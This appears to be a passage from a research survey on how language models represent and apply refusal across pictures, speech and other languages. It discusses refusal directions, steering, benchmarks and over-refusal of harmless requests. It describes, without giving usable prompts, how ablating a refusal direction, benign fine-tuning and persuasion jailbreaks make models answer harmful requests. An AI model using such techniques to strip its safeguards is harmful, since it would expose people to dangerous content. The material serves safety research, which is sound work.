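Without centring, Molmo2 refused 97% of the unsafe pictures but also 99% of the safe ones. With centring, it refused 68% of the unsafe pictures and 7% of the safe ones. Of all the repairs, this one best supports its diagnosis, because the team removed the centring step and counted refusals of harmless inputs. It also shows that these models encoded something about the pictures' content that they did not act on. It is uncertain whether they encoded harm or only an unpleasant subject, since the safe pictures were not chosen to look dangerous.

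MARS does not suit every model. It raised Qwen3.5 9B's harm gap from 23 to 51 points, but lowered the model's score on a test of college-level questions about pictures from 50.8 to 38.2.

### Do these accounts conflict?

Zou and colleagues found that pictures move requests towards the harmless side, and D'Incà and colleagues found that pictures lie towards refusal. The two teams measured different things:

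| Account | Models measured | Where the harm is | Starting point for measuring the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5, ShareGPT4V | In the words | The same request without a picture |
| Zou and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5, MiniGPT-4 | Mostly in the picture | The same request with a caption |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision | Mostly in the picture | Harmless requests with pictures |
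| D'Incà and colleagues | Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL, InternVL 3.5 | In a picture to be described | Zero, then plain coloured pictures |

The point from which projections are measured could explain much of the disagreement. A projection measured from zero can be high for every input, with or without a picture, so a high value doesn't show that the picture raised it. Token position is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because all four teams measured at the end of the input. The choice of layer may matter more, since Liu and colleagues plotted the last layer, Zou and colleagues found their clearest results in the middle layers, and the other two teams chose a layer for each model.

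Some of the disagreement is probably real, though, because the blank picture changed behaviour in opposite directions in different models. It made LLaVA 1.5 give more harmful answers, as the first two accounts predict, but made Qwen3-VL refuse more harmless requests. A common component pointing towards refusal could explain the extra refusals. However, D'Incà and colleagues studied the same Qwen model and found only slight overall separation in it, with the strongest pull towards refusal in Gemma.

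Models may also differ in how they represent refusal. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) kept the picture and the question the same and added an instruction to abstain when unsure. Answers and refusals then separated clearly along a refusal direction in Qwen3-VL, moderately in LLaVA 1.6 and hardly at all in Phi-3-Vision. In all three, the picture still influenced the output when the model declined to answer, so the refusals did not come from a failure to process it.

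The accounts of drift, a crossed boundary and a misplaced zero point could all be true of the same model. A picture could add a component that shifts the model's representation of every request, and the model would then refuse too little or too much depending on whether the shift points against or along the refusal direction. Probes trained on pictures in LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 were 65% accurate, which fits this explanation less well and suggests that older models also failed to recognise some of the harm.

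To settle this, a single study would have to present harmful and harmless requests in four forms: text alone, text with a blank picture, text with a caption, and text with the real picture. It would have to measure all of them along the same direction in both LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen3-VL. Comparing text alone with text and a blank picture would show the effect of having a picture at all. The distance between harmful and harmless requests with the real picture would show how much harm the model detects in the picture.

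## Speech and several channels at once

A spoken request passes through more steps than a written one before a language model can refuse it, so refusal can fail in more places.

### How speech reaches the language model

In a cascade, the simplest design, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and the language model receives only the transcript. Many other designs use an audio encoder to turn the recording into vectors and a connector to fit these to the language model, much as in models that accept pictures. Others convert the recording into sound tokens, drawn from a fixed set, that the language model processes alongside text tokens. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classifies audio models by these differences because a cascade discards accent and emotion, which the other designs can keep.

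A model that receives sound may still work mostly from the words. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compares speech models with cascades, which transcribe the speech and pass the text to a language model. Each cascade used the same language model as the speech model it was compared with. Ultravox, which uses Llama 3.1 8B, agreed closely with its cascade when sorting news stories by topic (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed much less with its cascade when judging whether a text was positive or negative (kappa of 0.54). Speech and a transcript may therefore be nearly the same test for Ultravox, but not for Qwen2-Audio.

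### Comparing text, speech and a transcript

To locate a failure, researchers can give a model the original text, a recording of it, and a transcript of that recording. For a harmful request, the main patterns would mean the following:

| Text | Transcript | Speech | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | Answers | The recording preserves the words, so the fault lies in the encoder, the connector or the language model's handling of sound |
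| Refuses | Answers | Answers | The recording or the recogniser lost words that signalled harm |
| Refuses | Answers | Refuses | The recogniser made an error that the speech model avoided |
| Answers | Answers | Answers | The model does not refuse this request in any form |
| Answers | Answers | Refuses | Sound makes the model more cautious, perhaps with harmless requests too |

The transcript has to go to the same language model that the speech model is built on, or differences between language models will look like effects of speech. In Billa's tests, using a different language model lowered kappa by up to 0.13. Developers may also have retrained the language model when they added speech, so it is best to give the transcript both to the original language model and, as text, to the speech model.

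A transcript can also be less accurate for some kinds of harm. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Whisper, a widely used recogniser, made noticeably more errors on unsafe conversations about self-harm than on most other categories. Noise also affects the comparison between speech and transcript. In Billa's tests, background chatter as loud as the speaker lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy at judging sentiment by 10.2 points and a Whisper cascade's by 2.6. A difference between speech and transcript in a noisy recording may therefore simply mean that the recogniser handled the noise better. Billa did not test refusal, so this comparison has yet to be made for safety behaviour.

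### What a recording adds to the words

A recording also carries the speaker's accent, voice, emotion and pace, along with background noise and silence. To isolate one of these, researchers keep the words fixed and change only that feature.

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 500 spoken requests that sound harmful but are harmless when heard with their background sounds, such as those of a video game or an emergency response. The models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the requests. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one. Faster speech increased refusals in one model and decreased them in another. There was no consistent pattern across models, and the requests share only 50 backgrounds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

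Refusals fell in every model when a written description of the background was added. This suggests that the models could use the information better in writing than in sound, but any extra text might have lowered refusals. Testing an unrelated description would help rule that out.

In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish failing to hear such a cue from failing to act on it. In one test, a child's voice asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb, a request whose wording is harmless. In one control, the researchers wrote the cue into the text, and in another they asked the model whether the speaker was a child or an adult. Leading models usually identified the cue when asked and responded appropriately when they read it, but often ignored it when they only heard it. This looks like a failure to act on a recognised risk, although, as with decoding checks, the model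 may not register the cue unless asked.

When the harm was in the words themselves, the models refused about as often in speech as in text. So speech does not generally weaken refusal, although it does in some models.

A recording may also affect refusal just by being present. To test this, researchers could attach speech that carries no request, such as a neutral sentence, to a written request, as they would a blank picture. Silence and plain noise would help show whether any effect comes from speech or from sound in general. Recordings without a request could also provide a zero point for measurements inside the model, as plain coloured pictures did for D'Incà and colleagues. They tested their method on images and video but not on sound.

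### Scoring only the requests a model understood

Aloufi and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal and Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio on 1,400 harmful requests, each as text and in the same synthetic voice. They scored safety only where the reply showed that the model had understood the request. These are the average results for speech across 14 categories of harm:

| Reply | Phi-4 | Qwen2-Audio |
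|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Harmless answer | 39.6% | 41.9% |
| Risky or harmful answer | 9.9% | 11.4% |

The two models differ little on average, and the 1.5-point difference in risky or harmful answers could easily be due to chance. Differences between categories are much larger. Phi-4 refused 85% of requests that would violate someone's privacy but only 10% of those on controversial topics.

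One measure of how much safety worsened from text to speech was 22% for Phi-4 and 31% for Qwen2-Audio. The models changed in opposite directions only on toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive language. Phi-4's replies were more toxic for speech, and Qwen2-Audio's were more toxic for text. This does not show that Qwen2-Audio refuses less in text, because toxicity does not measure refusal. Calm instructions for a crime, for example, can be harmful without being toxic. For terrorism, 13% of Phi-4's answers were risky or harmful, but their toxicity score was only about 1%.

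The comprehension check also has a weakness, because the judge inferred understanding from the same reply it scored for safety. Its instructions allowed a refusal to count as understood, so confused refusals could pass as safe. The safety labels are also uncertain. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 96% of the comprehension labels for the safety test, but on only 68% of the safety labels.

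### The same requests in one, two and three channels

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested understanding separately in *Omni-SafetyBench*. They turned 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, using text, pictures, video and speech alone or in combination. For each form, they asked the model a harmless question about what it saw or heard, and scored safety only if the model described it correctly. Five language models judged the replies by majority vote.

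If $a$ is the share of understood requests that drew harmful answers and $r$ is the share that the model refused, the safety score is

$$S = \frac{(1-a)(1+0.5\,r)}{1.5}$$

The consistency score is $e^{-5\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $S$ across the 24 forms. The score is 1 if a model is equally safe in all 24 forms. The table shows $a$ and the consistency score for six of the 11 models.

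| Model | Harmful, one channel | Harmful, two channels | Harmful, three channels | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 0.83 |

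A consistent model is not necessarily safe. Unified-IO 2 has the highest consistency because it answers most harmful requests in every form. When requests used one channel, VITA-1.5 gave the second-fewest harmful answers of the 11 models, but it failed much more often when they used two or three, so testing only single channels would have overstated its safety.

In the published ranking, Gemini 3 Pro ties with Gemini 2.5 Pro at an average safety score of 0.78, but its score does not follow from its published results. With three channels, it gave harmful answers to 27.5% of requests and refused 63.5%. The formula gives 0.64 for these rates, but the paper prints 0.75. Averaging over several forms cannot produce such a large difference. The published rates give average scores of 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.69 for Gemini 3 Pro, which puts Gemini 3 Pro about level with Qwen3-Omni.

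Pan and colleagues conclude that safety weakens as channels are combined, and point out that seven of the 11 models did worst on a three-channel form. Half of the 24 forms have three channels, however, so one would expect five or six by chance. The rates in the table are better evidence, but the number of channels is not the only thing that changes. Results for MiniCPM-o 2.6 show how much depends on which channels a request uses:

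| Form of the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 15.6% | 66.5% |
| Speech with a written instruction | 49.8% | 38.7% |
| Typed words in a picture with a written instruction | 62.3% | 28.3% |
| Picture, speech and a written instruction | 61.3% | 18.0% |

Adding speech to the image reduced refusals but did not increase harmful answers. Most of the increase in harm came when requests moved away from plain text. The benchmark has no harmless requests, so the harm gaps are unknown.

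After Pan and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o 2.6 on safety examples with pictures and text, harmful answers to spoken requests fell from 49.8% to 16.9%, although the training included no speech. This suggests that refusing spoken requests relies partly on the same mechanisms as refusing requests with pictures and text, unless the training simply made the model refuse more requests of every kind.

### Where refusal of speech takes effect

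Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for this machinery inside five audio models. They used 588 pairs of harmful and harmless spoken requests and computed the difference in means between the two groups at the last token of the prompt. They then removed this direction at one layer at a time and measured the model's leaning towards refusal:

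$$G = \log\sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}$$

Here $z_t$ is the score for token $t$ as the first token of the reply, $R$ contains typical openings of refusals, and $C$ contains typical openings of compliant answers. These are the results for harmful requests in Qwen2.5-Omni, where $G$ started at 6.85:

| Place of removal | Change in $G$ |
|---|---|
| Connector, one direction | −0.013 |
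| Connector, 16 directions | −0.14 |
| Language model, layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Language model, layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Language model, layer 17 | −9.19 |

The direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8, but removing it there changed very little. Refusal depended on it mainly in the later layers. Blanking the encoder's output lowered $G$ by 4.7, so the recording still had an effect.

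When Foo and Lee tested Qwen2.5-Omni on spoken requests, removing a direction computed from written requests had 99% of the effect of removing the one computed from speech. On written requests, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The model therefore seems to refuse spoken and written requests through much the same mechanism, as other models do across languages. It is less clear how much of this mechanism concerns harm, because the harmless requests followed templates and the harmful ones did not. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79.

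A lower $G$ did not always lead to harmful answers. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA's. Ultravox and DeSTA started with a higher $G$, so they probably still tended to refuse after the removal.

Qwen2.5-Omni refused all the harmful spoken requests in its baseline test, so these removals cannot explain why another model refuses a written request but answers the same request when it is spoken. The evidence for that failure is only behavioural, and researchers have not located the faulty step. To find it, they would have to take a model that fails on speech and measure the text, speech and transcript versions of the same harmful and harmless requests along a single direction.

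*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, by Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), offers a partial clue. The researchers trained two models on the same harmless questions, either as speech or as transcripts, and then tested them on harmful speech:

| Harmful answers | Before training | After speech | After transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
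| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

The audio encoder did not change during training, so the damage must have arisen in the layers after the encoder. Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detect harm but stop refusing. The unchanged encoder does not prove this, because those layers might no longer detect harm in its output. Roh and colleagues also found a weaker refusal signal in the late layers, but they computed each model's refusal direction from requests it had refused and requests it had answered. Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one, so its refusal direction may mostly reflect that request.

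### Restoring refusal by steering

For *SARSteer* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues paired harmful spoken questions with harmless ones in similar words, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. They tried steering with two directions computed from speech: the mean for harmless requests minus the mean for harmful ones, and the mean for refused harmful requests minus the mean for answered ones.

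Their own method, SARSteer, starts from text instead. They add a written refusal to harmful spoken requests and take the average change in activations, $v$. To protect harmless requests, they remove the part of $v$ that lies along the ten main directions in which harmless speech varies:

$$v_{\perp} = (I - UU^{\top})\,v$$

The columns of $U$ are those ten directions. During the reply, the method adds a small multiple of $v_{\perp}$ to the activations. The table also includes AdaShield, a defence that adds a written safety instruction. The harm gaps, in percentage points, are the published balanced refusal rates converted to another scale.

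| Method | Qwen2-Audio: harmful answers | Qwen2-Audio: harm gap | Kimi-Audio: harmful answers | Kimi-Audio: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 40 | 15.6% | 23 |
| AdaShield | 30.0% | 40 | 0.0% | 5 |
| Harmless minus harmful speech | 84.0% | 22 | 72.4% | 38 |
| Refused minus answered speech | 90.8% | 8 | 30.7% | 59 |
| SARSteer | 10.8% | 60 | 10.0% | 78 |

AdaShield eliminated harmful answers in Kimi-Audio, but it also almost eliminated the harm gap. SARSteer did best on both measures in Qwen2-Audio and had the largest harm gap in Kimi-Audio. On a second set of requests, based on AdvBench, Qwen2-Audio's harm gap with SARSteer was about 70 points.

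Lin and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that speech activations are unsuitable for steering. Adding "harmless minus harmful" pushes a request towards the harmless side, which should reduce refusal if speech works like text. The increase in harmful answers is therefore expected if steering worked but in the wrong direction. Adding "refused minus answered" should have increased refusal, and its failure in Qwen2-Audio is harder to explain. However, Foo and Lee raised $G$ by 7.24 in Qwen2.5-Omni by adding a speech-derived direction to harmless requests, so speech directions can promote refusal in at least one model.

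Yang, Chun and colleagues used steering to try to reduce three models' refusals of harmless speech, subtracting a direction computed from speech. This lowered false refusals but also refusals of harmful requests, and the overall balance became worse. SARSteer adds the same vector to every request, yet it widened the harm gap in both models on the bank-statement type of pairs. The models must therefore still have distinguished many harmful spoken requests from similar harmless ones, even where they had answered both before steering.

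## What the findings say about how refusal is represented

Steering has restored at least some refusals of requests made in other languages, with pictures or in speech, so in many models changing the form of a request does not destroy the ability to refuse. The results so far fit four accounts of what that ability consists of, and these accounts make different predictions about a request that changes form but keeps its content.

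### Four accounts and their predictions

The simplest account is that a model has one refusal direction and refuses any request that activates it strongly enough, whatever the request's form. The threshold account adds that the model compares a harm score, shared across forms, with a threshold that suits English text. It attributes failures outside English to the lower scores that other forms produce. The separation account holds that models represent harm and refusal separately and link them unreliably. The late-assembly account holds that refusal develops in the last layers or during the reply, in parts of the model that depend on the request's form.

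| Account | What happens when a new form defeats refusal | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | The request activates the direction too weakly | Refusals in the new form survive removal of the English direction |
| Threshold | Harmful requests still score above harmless ones, but below the threshold | The two groups overlap, or the model answers harmful requests that score above the threshold |
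| Separation | The harm signal stays about the same while the refusal signal drops | The two signals always rise and fall together |
| Late assembly | Signals look normal at the end of the prompt, but late parts of the model fail to produce a refusal | The state at the end of the prompt already settles whether the model refuses, in every form |

The accounts can overlap. For example, the threshold account assumes a shared direction, and late assembly could be why the link between harm and refusal is unreliable.

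Wang and colleagues provide some support for a threshold. When they plotted activations in several languages, the harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones that the models refused. Moving the activations of refused requests towards those of the answered harmful ones made the models answer 20% to 70% of the requests they had refused.

But a threshold works only if harmful requests keep scoring above harmless ones, and Balani and Panda's results with harder harmless requests cast doubt on whether this holds for low-resource languages. Balani and Panda also point out that a new threshold can restore refusals even when the signal is weak, so the success of Aziz and colleagues' repair does not show that the signal was intact.

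### Harm and refusal at different tokens

The main evidence for separation comes from Zhao and colleagues, who compared the token position at the end of the user's instruction with the one at the end of the whole prompt, after the chat markers. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the markers after the instruction were missing, which suggested that refusal might form at those markers.

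The test of this idea used activations for harmful instructions that a model refused and harmless ones that it answered, which formed two clusters. The next step was to check which cluster the activations fell into when the model made a mistake.

| Mistake | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to the harmful cluster | Closer to the harmless cluster |
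| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to the harmless cluster | Closer to the harmful cluster |

At the last token of the instruction, activations group by whether the request is harmful, while at the end of the prompt they group by whether the model is about to refuse. None of the neighbouring positions the researchers tried showed the grouping by harm.

Each position gives its own direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, yet steering along either made models refuse harmless instructions. To tell the directions apart, the researchers added a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For harmful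 instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, because a push towards refusal would not make a model say "Certainly". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, pointed out that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by promoting words that express refusal in the context. If so, it pushes towards "No" however the model judges the instruction, and an unchanged "No" is not evidence that the judgement stayed the same. The team's slides are consistent with this reading, since adding the refusal direction to a harmful instruction also produced "No".

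Some jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, as the separation account predicts. On Qwen2, a detector based on the harm signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to couple the harm and refusal directions improves safety, which would make sense if a weak link between them had caused the failures. Neither result concerns translation or encoding.

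The token position also matters for the dispute over thresholds. Balani and Panda meant their probe to detect harm, but they took activations at the end of the full chat prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. The probe's failure in Amharic could therefore partly reflect missing refusals rather than a missing signal of harm. Repeating the test at the last token of the instruction would help distinguish the two, but activations there are harder to compare across languages because that token varies, whereas the chat prompt always ends with the same marker.

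### More than one refusal direction

Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were fairly consistent across categories of harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers a wider range of refusals, including replies to requests that are incomplete, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person with a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for the paper's 11 categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

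Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often Gemma refused. At the reported strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, which left little room for differences. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. For instance, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while directions from safety data produced remarks about harm or the law.

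Removing the directions revealed larger differences. The table gives the share of previously refused requests that the models no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Computed from all 11 categories together | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

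A simple model shows how a mixed direction could work so much better. Suppose that each category's direction is the sum of a part that all categories share and an equally long part of its own, and that these parts are all perpendicular. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If researchers average $n$ of them and remove the result, the share of the common part that disappears is

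$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the average and the common part. Removing one category's direction takes away half of the common part, and removing the average of 11 takes away eleven twelfths.

The cosine similarities alone are poor evidence that the directions have a common part related to refusal. For ten of the directions, the researchers subtracted the average of the same harmless prompts, which can produce a similarity of about 0.5 between otherwise unrelated groups. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also reports that activations in four models varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the marker before the reply, so unrelated directions there could have similarities of 0.4 to 0.5 by chance. The success of the mixed direction is better evidence, because it shows that the common part affects refusal.

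These categories matter for encoded requests, which a model may decline because it cannot handle the text. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. If a model still refuses harmless requests in look-alike characters after the same removal, the cause is probably the form of the text and not supposed harm. The paper's figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile. According to the text, removing it made refusals of harmful requests collapse, but it undid at most 14% of refusals in the mixed test set.

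Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. They required that adding a direction steadily increase refusal, and that removing it make the model answer harmful requests with little change on harmless ones. They then searched for whole regions in which every direction meets these requirements. Such a region is a cone, made up of all the combinations

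$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ perpendicular directions $b_i$, apart from zero. They found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, though less so in larger Qwen models.

Removing one direction changed how strongly a perpendicular one appeared in later layers, because the layers in between are not linear. A stricter standard, called representational independence, therefore requires that removing either direction leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to this standard and still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together was more effective than removing the usual difference-in-means direction.

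Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. But independent directions could contribute to a single decision. Suppose two directions each add 5 points to a score and the model refuses above 6. Removing either stops the refusal, adding to either encourages it, and neither affects the other. Researchers would find two refusal directions although the model makes one comparison. The search may also have favoured directions similar to the usual one, because steering with that direction produced the example answers and refusals that guided the search.

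On both readings, translating a request into Thai might remove one contribution to refusal and leave the others in place. If removing a direction found using English requests then stops the Thai refusals, this shows that the two languages' representations of refusal overlap, but not that they are identical.

### Shared meaning without shared refusal

A refusal mechanism shared across languages would be less surprising if models represent meaning similarly in every language. Wang and colleagues based their hypothesis partly on 2024 work by Wendler and colleagues, which they cite as evidence that models trained mostly on English often use it as an implicit pivot, so that processing passes through something close to English even when the request and reply are in another language. They also cite 2025 work by Brinkmann and colleagues on grammatical concepts that models represent similarly in very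 different languages.

Ravisankar and colleagues' patching of Italian questions and the nearly parallel harmfulness directions in Sarvam-30B, both recent results described earlier, suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* also reports that when the researchers translated the model's intermediate activations into words, English terms such as "harmful" appeared by layer 9, even for requests in Indian languages. But the model was writing most of its reasoning in Latin script, so these words may reflect the text it was producing and not a general use of English as an intermediate step.

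Even if a model represented a request's meaning the same way in every language, encoding and medium, it might not refuse consistently, because models seem to learn meaning and refusal at different times. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tracks both through the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. By the end of pretraining, the directions that distinguish moral from neutral text had a similarity of 0.999 with their final pretrained form. Fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training left them almost unchanged. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model.

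Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to 0%, but the model's score for moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 and 0.75). The model evidently did not need the direction to judge right and wrong. If developers train a model to refuse using mostly English examples, its refusals may depend on features that are strong in English and weaker elsewhere, even when the model understands the request equally well.

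Copying more of the moral representation between 42 pairs of matched requests had a growing effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral representation. A change of form could therefore preserve most of a request's meaning and still lose the narrow part that triggers refusal. This causal result comes only from OLMo-3. In Llama 3.1, refusal seemed to draw on moral content more broadly, so the explanation may differ between models.

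### The refusal direction that barely steers Sarvam-30B

One pair of findings seems to conflict directly. Wang and colleagues could control refusal in 14 languages with a direction computed from English. In Sarvam-30B, adding a refusal direction produced a refusal in at most one of five cases. The two directions share a name, but the researchers computed them very differently:

| | Refusal direction in Wang and colleagues' models | Refusal direction in Sarvam-30B | Harmfulness direction in Sarvam-30B |
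|---|---|---|---|
| Averages compared | Harmful requests that the model tends to refuse, and harmless requests | Replies that refused and replies that complied | Harmful requests and their harmless counterparts |
| Token position | Chat markers after the request | Where the model gives its verdict | In the request |
| Intervention | Removal at every layer, or addition at one | Addition | Addition at layer 10 for every new token |
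| Result | Large changes in refusal in most languages | Refusal in 0 or 1 of 5 cases | Refusal in 65% of cases |

The harmfulness direction in Sarvam-30B is the closest match to Wang and colleagues' direction, and it does steer the model. Most of the conflict is therefore a difference in naming. Wang and colleagues also chose their direction by testing which candidate most reduced refusal, which would probably have ruled out a direction that accompanied refusal without causing it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* describes no such selection for its refusal direction.

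Five cases are also very few. If the refusal direction in Sarvam-30B really worked 65% of the time, five attempts would still produce at most one success about 5% of the time. If the direction is truly weak, its position may be the reason. The model has already written out its reasoning by the time it gives its verdict, so replies that refuse and those that comply differ partly because different text came before them. Adding the average difference does not supply that text.

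The type of model could also matter. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, while Wang and colleagues tested dense models, which use the same MLPs for every token. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* gives some support to late assembly in reasoning models that are not especially safe. Some attention heads in these models lowered the refusal score just before the answer, and silencing such heads, 3% of the total, reduced attack success to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short shrank the late drop in the score and made the models refuse more often.

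The high refusal score during the reasoning is harder to interpret because the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary chat, so it may partly detect a harmful topic. In that case, the models had recognised harm but had not necessarily begun to refuse. The experiments also did not compare languages, so the main evidence that the late parts differ between languages is still the experts in Sarvam-30B, whose low overlap at the last layer could be noise.

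A direct comparison would apply Wang and colleagues' procedure to Sarvam-30B, including the selection step and the removal at every layer. It would also compute a direction from refused and answered requests in a dense model, at the point where the reply begins. If a direction computed this way steers the dense model but not Sarvam-30B, the difference comes from the models, not the method.

### What successful steering shows

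Barez and colleagues give the usual interpretation of steering, which is that if changing activations along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, this is evidence that the representation influences the behaviour. The same result is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

One reason is the size of the intervention. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) first created a case in which an edit clearly replaced something the model used. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other. When they changed the next move, the result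 changed to match, which would not happen if the edit simply pushed the model towards one answer.

Ordinary steering, by contrast, worked without recreating the state that the model normally reaches at the chosen layer. Steering Qwen to put verbs into the past tense achieved 54% of the effect of copying in the natural activations at that layer and all later ones, and steering Llama to translate into Spanish achieved 82%. But the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change, and they did little when the researchers shrank them to natural size. Copying the natural activation at the chosen layer alone had less than 2% of the full effect.

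*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the related risk that a large push can move activations outside the range that later layers learned to process. This objection does not always apply to refusal directions. Arditi and colleagues added the difference in means without rescaling it, and the push in Sarvam-30B was about 27% of the activation's usual length. However, researchers often add a refusal direction at every token, including tokens where harmful and harmless requests would not normally differ by that amount.

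Many different vectors can also have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show this with a short argument. For a small change $v$ to the activations, the model's output scores change by approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive each score is to each activation. If another vector $v_0$ has no effect on the scores, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

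$$J(v+v_0) = Jv$$

Whenever such a $v_0$ exists, infinitely many vectors have the same effect on the output, so we cannot tell from the output which one the model uses. In experiments on traits such as politeness, vectors from two methods had similar effects although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This evidence is less convincing because the experiments compared the steered replies with each other. Two vectors that both did very little would also have passed this test, which might explain why vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 seemed equivalent.

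Removing a direction is usually better evidence than adding one, because removal takes away something that was present in the normal run. But removal does not identify a unique direction either, since removing any direction in one of Wollschläger and colleagues' cones affects refusal.

Restoring refusal in Yoruba by adding an English refusal direction does not show that the model failed to refuse because that signal was missing. To test this, researchers could measure how much lower each Yoruba request scores along the direction than its English version, then add back that amount at the same layer and token. They would do the same for harmless requests. If the model then refused the harmful requests and still answered the harmless ones, the missing signal would be a likely cause of the failure. If it still answered the harmful ones, the cause would probably be in another direction or a later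 step.
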